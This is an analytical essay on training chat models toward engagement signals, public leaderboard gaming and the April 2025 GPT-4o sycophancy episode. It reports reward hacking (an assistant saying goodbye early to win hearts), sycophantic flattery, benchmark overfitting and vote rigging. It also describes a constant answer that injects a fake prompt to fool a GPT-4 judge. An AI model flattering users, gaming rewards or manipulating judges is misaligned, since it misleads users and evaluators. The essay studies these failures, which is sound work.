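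Before training an assistant on predicted hearts, Meta checked whether the predictions matched real ones. For each of ten earlier versions of the assistant, it averaged predicted hearts over 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Meta had not directly optimised any of those versions for hearts, so the result shows that the score could rank ordinary candidates, but not what would happen once an assistant was trained to produce replies that scored well.

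### Three versions of Meta AI

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and the algorithm trained it towards the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drift. The score gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed.

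| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted hearts (average score) | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The changes in real hearts come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. At a base rate of 0.1%, that means roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The aggressive version's gain is well beyond chance. The moderate version's gain only just passes the usual test for significance, and its true margin of error is probably wider than calculated, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one enthusiastic user may give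 dozens of hearts.

Predicted hearts rose by 18% and 33%, so they were still a fair guide to real hearts after Meta had trained on them. Hearts themselves were a less reliable guide to whether an answer was good.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between rewards are meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. The helpfulness scores are a reward model's estimates, since no users rated the three versions for helpfulness.

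Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give hearts as a pleasant conversation ends. This is causal Goodhart, since saying goodbye earlier doesn't make a conversation pleasant. When one user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

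Han and colleagues saw this as reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline asks what is on their mind. The reply with more predicted hearts reassures them that tough times pass and offers a list of resources. That may be comforting, but an assistant that doesn't ask often won't find out what the problem is.

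To limit the damage, the team tried several weights and chose one that reduced helpfulness only slightly. They also suggested a better method but left it for later work. It would reward predicted hearts only if an answer's helpfulness score were already high, so hearts could no longer make up for an unhelpful answer. The assistant could still say goodbye when the user was actually leaving.

The paper reports no retention figures for the new versions, although the link with retention was a main reason for choosing hearts. If the first-day share was a share of all replies, the aggressive version raised it by about 0.03 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. The correlation the researchers found would predict almost no change in retention from such a small rise.

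### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

People on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters, share them and chat with them, mostly for entertainment and company. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta tested seven internally before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by spring 2025. The researchers' aim was to raise engagement, which they measured in two ways over seven-day A/B tests:

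$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days on which person } i \text{ engaged}}{\text{days in the test}}$$

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{total engagement in the group}}{\text{number of people who engaged at all}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group, and total engagement is a count such as messages sent. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the old one's.

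Depth excludes everyone who stayed away, so a team can raise it by losing casual users. Suppose each group has 100 people. With the old version, 20 enthusiasts chat every day and send 30 messages each over the week, while 20 casual users turn up once and send 2 each. Breadth is about 23% and depth is 16 messages. If a new version drives away the casual users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 30, a lift of 88%. The loss shows up in breadth, which falls to 20%, a lift of −12.5%.

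An algorithm can't train directly on how many days people come back, so Meta used a composite reward. Its main component was a reward model trained on annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. Smaller models predicted users' reactions, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues prioritised the annotators' judgements because they could control the quality of those judgements, whereas data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

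After each release, the team gathered new conversations, collected new comparisons and retrained the reward models. Guessing would match annotators' choices 50% of the time. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of stored conversations, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Each retraining restored accuracy on the newest batch to at least 72%. In a separate A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

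The table gives the results for the eight public releases. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Internal traffic is conversations that Meta's own teams and contractors had with the model.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
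| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight releases, which Nie and colleagues summarise as gains in 7 of 8. Only six releases improved both, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. In four of those six, both gains exceeded the margin of error. The record is still impressive, since two of the eight releases raised depth by more than 18%, while Kohavi put the typical gain from a website improvement at 0.1% to 1%.

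Some of the gains had little to do with conversation. In version 9, Meta let characters produce pictures on request, and a test against a text-only version found that this raised breadth by 1.7%, which was that release's entire gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues describe as the main driver of engagement. A team that used breadth to measure conversational quality would have concluded, on very little evidence, that its characters had become better at talking.

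### How version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any release on user traffic, 70.7%, according to the reward model's scores. On internal traffic its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning that the old version scored higher more often. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimising the reward model's score.

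The team then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

The evidence for the ceiling is thin. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but they report 68.1% on user traffic for version 14, which is above it, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the ceiling and did very well. Version 12 stands out much more clearly by the gap between its win rates, which was 27 points, compared with no more than 11 for any other release. Even so, a rule based on one failure could fit by chance.

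Across the eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the lift in depth is only about 0.1, or about 0.5 without version 12. Eight releases are too few for a precise figure, but it makes sense that the correlation is lower than the 0.95 for hearts. The hearts model predicted the same reaction it was trained on, whereas the characters' reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons of single replies, and people's behaviour over a week depends on much else. Han and colleagues also caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than hearts.

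### Emojis, lists and catchphrases

To stop the model from scoring well through surface style, the team tracked "artefact features", which are simple properties of a reply such as its length, the number of emojis or whether it contains "I feel like". The team compared each feature in the replies that annotators chose and the ones they rejected, to catch any feature that a reward model might learn to reward for its own sake. The team also discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or emoji count, and measured the features again after each stage of training.

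In one experiment, the researchers deleted every emoji before the reward model scored a reply, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to the bubbly wording that usually comes with emojis. Either way, changing the reward was not enough, and the training conversations had to be cleaned too. The team wrote a program to remove stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from them, which reduced repetitive phrases in live use by 60%.

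The researchers also link version 12's failure to heavy emoji use. This is doubtful, because their appendix lists emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies and 20.2% of those from version 10, which did better.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues found that predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation agreed well with their main reward model when used to compare finished versions. But they judged these predictions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

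People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one. They wait for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers above questions. People also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks, good wishes and flattery are common, so the model learns to score these highly too. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. These two habits could also explain Meta AI's early goodbyes and lack of questions.

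The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies between activities, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. Finally, a user who was already happy several messages ago is more likely to react well now, and the model gives too much weight to that earlier mood.

These last two biases probably do less direct harm in training. When the algorithm compares several replies to one prompt, the activity and the earlier mood are the same for all of them, so they can't favour one reply over another. But they make the reward model look more accurate at judging replies than it is. Users' habits of reacting late and at the end are more dangerous, because the assistant controls whether it asks a question or says goodbye.

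Meta therefore used its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies to include in the fine-tuning data, rather than optimising them directly.

The programme also improved some qualities that engagement doesn't measure. Replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, mainly because annotators marked and rewrote them. The team also fixed a fault that made the model answer Hindi speakers in English. Other abilities suffered. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general Llama model of the same size. This loss matters little for chatting with fictional characters but is serious for a general assistant.

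### Whether people return to what is useful

None of this settles whether engagement is a sign of quality. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes the companies' case that if ChatGPT helps people, they will come back and eventually pay for it, so the company's interests match theirs. OpenAI therefore looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to". It rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and adds that less time in the product often means the product worked.

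This argument has some merit, because coming back takes more effort than tapping an emoji, and by then a person may have found out that last week's answer was wrong. Someone who got bad advice can also switch to a competitor. By OpenAI's reasoning, breadth is a reasonable measure but depth is a poor one, because a person with a tax question would rather send two messages than ten. Depth is a better measure for Meta's characters than it is for OpenAI's assistant, since many of their users come for the conversation itself.

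But people also return out of habit or loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles a compulsion.

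The assigned conditions made no significant difference, according to the paper's October 2025 revision. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, split the participants into ten equal groups by total usage time. Most people stayed near the required 140 minutes, but a few used the chatbot for much longer. The groups with the heaviest use socialised significantly less by the end and showed significantly more dependence and problematic use.

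The link between heavy use and feeling worse is a correlation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, makes the same point. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and a person having a bad month might have turned to the chatbot more and felt worse anyway. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without it. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

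The correlation matters even if the chatbot caused none of the harm. A company that treats heavy use as a sign of quality assumes that its heaviest users benefit most, but in this trial they were doing worst on these four outcomes. A measure like depth is especially vulnerable to this error because it averages total use, and a few very heavy users can raise that average substantially.

Defenders of engagement metrics can reasonably argue that a version that increases everyone's use in an A/B test may do so by being more useful, whatever the differences between light and heavy users. The trial also didn't measure what people got done, so someone who spent hours with ChatGPT may have used the time productively, for example to write a thesis.

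Testing that reply requires a trial that gives people different versions of an assistant and tracks what happens to them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one Llama model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

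In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. But the warmer versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

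Kirk and colleagues found that 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more. But 23% came to want it more while liking it less, and the warmer versions produced this pattern in roughly one extra person in every 23. Return visits from people like these would be a misleading sign of quality.

The trial is limited evidence about return visits because its daily sessions were part of the study. It measured attachment and intentions, not how often people would have come back unprompted. Its results on how opinions change over time apply more directly to Meta's characters. At the rates Kirk and colleagues measured, the warm versions would still have led by more than 9 points after a week of weekday sessions, so a seven-day A/B test would have ended before most of their advantage wore off.

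## How public rankings of chat models are gamed

Companies test new models on their own users and also compete for votes on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A high rank brings publicity and can influence customers and investors. A model can rank higher than it deserves if its developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result, trains it on conversations from the site, or makes it answer in a style that voters like regardless of content.

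A chat model's ranking can be inflated without any intention to cheat. Developers usually finish with several candidate models and release the one with the best scores. They also train on the most realistic conversations they can get. If raters prefer long, tidy answers, a reward model trained on their ratings will score such answers higher, and the assistant will write more of them. Intent is easier to infer when a company enters a version made for the ranking and releases a different one, or when someone rigs the votes.

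### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes with data on 243 models. Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated how many unreleased models companies were testing under codenames on Chatbot Arena. The site's public data left these models out. Between January and March 2025, the researchers' software collected about 5,900 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. On the main ranking, 27 codenamed models identified themselves as Meta's and 10 as Google's. These counts are estimates, because a model can be wrong about who made it. The study also covered the period just before Meta released Llama 4, so other companies may have tested more models than it found.

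LMArena published scores only for models that the public could use. A company could therefore test many versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other results private.

As with the best of 100 candidates, the highest of several noisy ratings is too high on average, even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. The top rating falls below 1,200 only if all ten copies were unlucky in their voters and prompts. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one copy's rating is $x$ or lower, the chance that all $N$ ratings are $x$ or lower is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller. On average, the best rating exceeds a typical one by

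$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^N\right)dx$$

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score from ten copies is about 8 points too high, from 27 about 10 and from 50 about 11.

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation. A summary in their paper says that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the section describing the simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. The larger figure probably comes from an earlier version, since LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes a claimed gain of more than 100 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. In its own simulation, which started from real votes, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points,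 a lead that wins about 52% of votes.

The two simulations differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, separates luck in the voting from real differences between versions. The effect of luck fades as new users vote on the released model. Real differences persist, but the organisers argue that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

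The organisers are right about luck, and 11 points is a plausible estimate of its effect. But even when the differences between versions are real, the ranking can be unfair if some developers test many versions and others test one. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer had picked the best of several versions.

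The researchers also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that published the higher score would have gained four places by chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

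LMArena also stressed that companies couldn't report their highest score from testing, because it published only the released model's score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer, since a company can use the test scores to choose which model to release. He asked LMArena to state how many versions a company had tested and how the unreleased ones had scored.

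### Who had access

The rest of the dispute was mostly about whether the site favoured large companies.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing of several versions was an unstated policy | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 |
| A few large companies benefited | Any developer could test as many versions as the site could handle, and Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI |
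| Fully open-source models received only about 9% of the data | Open models accounted for 40.9% |
| Some companies' models appeared in far more battles | The site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience |

LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree about the share of open models mainly because they define "open" differently. LMArena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download, though the developer may withhold the training data or restrict use. Singh and colleagues counted these separately from fully open models and estimated their share at 29.7%. Adding the two groups gives nearly 39%, close to LMArena's figure.

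The reply about equal access is weaker, because a rule that is open to everyone doesn't help developers who don't know about it. Cohere could get private tests once it asked, but according to Singh and colleagues, it had never used them before this study. They also found no private models from academic laboratories.

Cohere had a stake in the study's findings. The project began after its staff noticed that one of their models was appearing in few battles, and the recommended changes would help companies like Cohere. The researchers disclosed this, and their co-authors included academics from Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The organisers also had an interest in defending their ranking. Both sides agree on most of the facts about private testing, so readers can judge the arguments without trusting either side.

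### Training on the ranking's conversations

When a company runs its model on its own servers during a battle, it can see what the visitor typed. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Old prompts also help to predict new ones, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts in Cohere's traffic reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To find out how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but a different share of the training data came from battles on the site. The copies answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

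| Share of training data from the site | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the paper's "112%" gain), which brought the model level with Llama 3.1 8B. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge, so the result is no evidence of how people would vote on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with the live ranking. But that correlation was measured on existing models and might weaken for models trained on the site's own prompts.

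They interpret the result as overfitting, meaning that the models learned the habits of one test instead of a general skill. Their evidence is that the MMLU scores didn't rise, which is weak because a model can become much better at conversation without learning more facts for a multiple-choice test. The conversations came from real people, so training on them may also have improved answers for users elsewhere. Testing the same three models on prompts from a different group of users would help settle whether they overfitted.

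Training on the site's data is ordinary development if the aim is to answer people like the site's users well. It becomes gaming if the aim is a higher rank, but outsiders can rarely tell which aim a developer had. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) cites Google's Gemma models as an example of fine-tuning on the site's chats to raise a rating. Even an honest effort may serve other users poorly if they ask about different things. Singh and colleagues mention a set of 33,000 conversations from the site with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

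### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's ranking, labelled experimental and described as "optimized for conversationality". It took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Meta released to the public ranked only 32nd, as The Decoder (2025) reported. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and its answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that the released version didn't write like this.

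LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets, and said the uneven quality users had noticed was due to hosting services that hadn't yet set the models up properly.

Meta had openly labelled its entry "experimental", and a drop of 30 places can look worse than it is because many models have similar scores. Still, anyone who chose the public model because of its rank got a different model from the one that had been ranked. Meta's intent is fairly clear, since it said what it had optimised the entry for. It's less clear that the optimisation itself was wrong. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argued that if testing and data help companies optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Meta could have answered much of the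 criticism by releasing the version that people had voted for.

### Correcting for style and length

LMArena already had a correction for this kind of appeal, called style control. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma(z_A-z_B))}}$$

Here $z$ measures a feature of an answer, such as its length or amount of formatting, and the software estimates $\gamma$ from the votes. If voters tend to choose longer answers even after accounting for the models' strengths, $\gamma$ for length is positive, and the formula attributes part of a long-winded model's success to length instead of strength.

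Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of about 70 points. If A's longer answers contribute 0.2 to the exponent, adjusting for length reduces the estimated lead to about 36 points, and A's expected win rate between answers of equal length is 55%.

With style control on, which corrects for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. The released version ranked far lower, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could have come from a chattier tone, other habits that the correction doesn't measure, or better answers.

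Style control also doesn't distinguish padding from added information in long answers. If voters choose longer answers partly for the extra information, the correction will treat some useful content as style. The effect of style also varies with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the organisers stopped applying the correction by default to their ranking of search assistants in August 2025, after finding that style affected those votes differently.

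AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts with an LLM judge, uses a similar correction. The judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and a formula then estimates how often the tested model would have won if the two answers had been equally long. This estimate, called the length-controlled win rate, reduces the advantage of padding, but it can also favour an answer for being short.

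### A constant answer that beat the judges

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that an LLM judge can fail badly. They entered a "null model", a program that gives the same useless reply to every prompt, in three benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
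| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

On AlpacaEval, the judge received a form containing the user's prompt and both answers. The null model's answer imitated the end of this form, then added a fake prompt, "Output nothing", with two blank answers. The judge evaluated the fake comparison instead of the real one. Because both answers were blank, it defaulted to its usual preference for the first answer, and the null model's text exploited this bias to win. This worked whether the null model's answer came first or second, so swapping the order of the answers, a common precaution, didn't prevent it.

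The researchers also tuned an opening string of characters by trial and error, using public prompts unrelated to the benchmarks. Without that string, the text still had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval. With it, the uncorrected win rate was 76.9%, and the correction for length raised this to 86.5% because the text was short.

Cruder constant answers, which contained only self-praise or an instruction to pick them, won less than 1% of comparisons. All these results come from a GPT-4 version released in 2023, so they don't show how current judges would score such answers. A null model would also be useless as a real product, because anyone who read two of its answers would notice they were the same. Even so, the experiment shows that teams using LLM judges should keep the answers separate from the judge's instructions and read a sample of the winning answers.

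A judge can also be biased when nobody is cheating. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge between the copies. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time. This experiment can't show which judge was closer to human opinion. But a team that trains on a model's answers and then uses the same model as a judge may see its score rise for that reason alone.

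### Rigged votes

Anyone can vote in a public ranking, including people who want a particular model to win. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to game such rankings on more than 100,000 real votes covering 55 models.

A dishonest voter can help a model even in battles where it doesn't appear, because voting for a weaker model over one of its rivals lowers the rival's rating. One study tested a simple strategy of voting for the favoured model whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two. With up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of the total, this moved models up by as many as 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the ratings before each vote moved them up by as many as 20. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

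The voter has to recognise the anonymous models, which is feasible. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with a precision above 80% by calculating how likely each candidate was to have written the answer and choosing the most likely one. Closed models were harder to identify, but the researchers still did better than chance.

Supporters of a model can also raise its ranking without casting dishonest votes. If the model is unusually good in one language, they can write all their prompts in that language and vote for the better answer. A filter for suspicious votes would struggle to catch this. The same thing can also happen by accident. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the site's traffic in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, which would have helped any model that was good at Russian.

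A developer could also enter up to ten copies of a third model that the developer's own model beats more easily than rival models do. This usually raised the developer's model by one to seven places, although one model rose from 19th to 4th. Combining the methods raised a model by up to 45 places. However, Fleisig and colleagues worked with stored votes. On the live site, an attacker would have to get past filters and outweigh many more genuine votes.

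In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) asked how few votes could change which model ranks first. In a set of 57,477 votes on 64 models, reversing three well-chosen votes changed the leader, as did adding nine. Random changes barely affected the order, so ordinary voter mistakes are much less of a threat than targeted changes.

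The number of changes needed is small mainly because the top models are nearly tied. Producing a new order that held up after allowing for the margins of error took about 13 times as many changes, on average across the researchers' datasets. Readers can avoid being misled in many of these cases by treating models with overlapping margins of error as tied.

### The rules in 2026

Arena has dealt with some of these problems. In July 2025, it strengthened two existing filters. One removes excess copies of the most common prompts, which cuts about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026, it found that in one new type of battle, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one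 they had just been talking to. It now corrects for both biases in the same way as it does for style.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Maverick problem. A company that wants a score listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model to the public. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until the model can be retested. An April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies choose a system prompt for the evaluation of a public model, but the current text no longer mentions this.

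Singh and colleagues asked Arena to set a fixed limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has done neither. Companies may test several versions, limited only by the site's capacity, and they receive the results privately, along with conversations they can use to improve their models. Arena does now publish a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had also requested.

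If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new people have voted. This is a sensible way to correct for luck, which matters most when there are few votes, and a rating can settle after as few as 1,000. LMArena estimated that luck gives the best of 50 versions an extra 11 points at 3,000 votes. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, that advantage would be about 19 points at 1,000. New votes will remove it, but the company will still benefit from having tried 50 styles and released the one that Arena's visitors liked best.

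## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that users had preferred in tests. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. Some of the company's testers had sensed a problem beforehand, but OpenAI relied on the good scores and released it anyway.

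Most of the detail comes from two accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks its models and what it got wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The checks before a release

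OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into a single model. That model went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations graded it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them mainly to track progress.
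- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it behaved.
- Small A/B tests compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

None of the release checks measured sycophancy. But as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that they should not flatter users or agree with them all the time.

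### A reward for thumbs-up

The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer training data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wondered who regularly presses the button, and quoted the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone asking about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant, which a paid rater does not. Meta's researchers later found that their own predictions of thumbs-up also leaned towards thanks and praise.

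Users' reactions had shaped GPT-4o well before April. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers therefore kept using signals from users in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

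OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To use invented numbers, suppose the old model favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Engineers who test each change alone will still see the candid reply win by 0.6, but with all three changes it loses by 0.2. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI's account gives no weights or measurements.

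### HH and GG

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. OpenAI A/B tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on some of its users. One version stood out and later became known inside the company as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought something was wrong with it. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

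OpenAI's own account is milder. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference matters because a team can quickly test for a named fault but can do much less about a vague sense that something is wrong.

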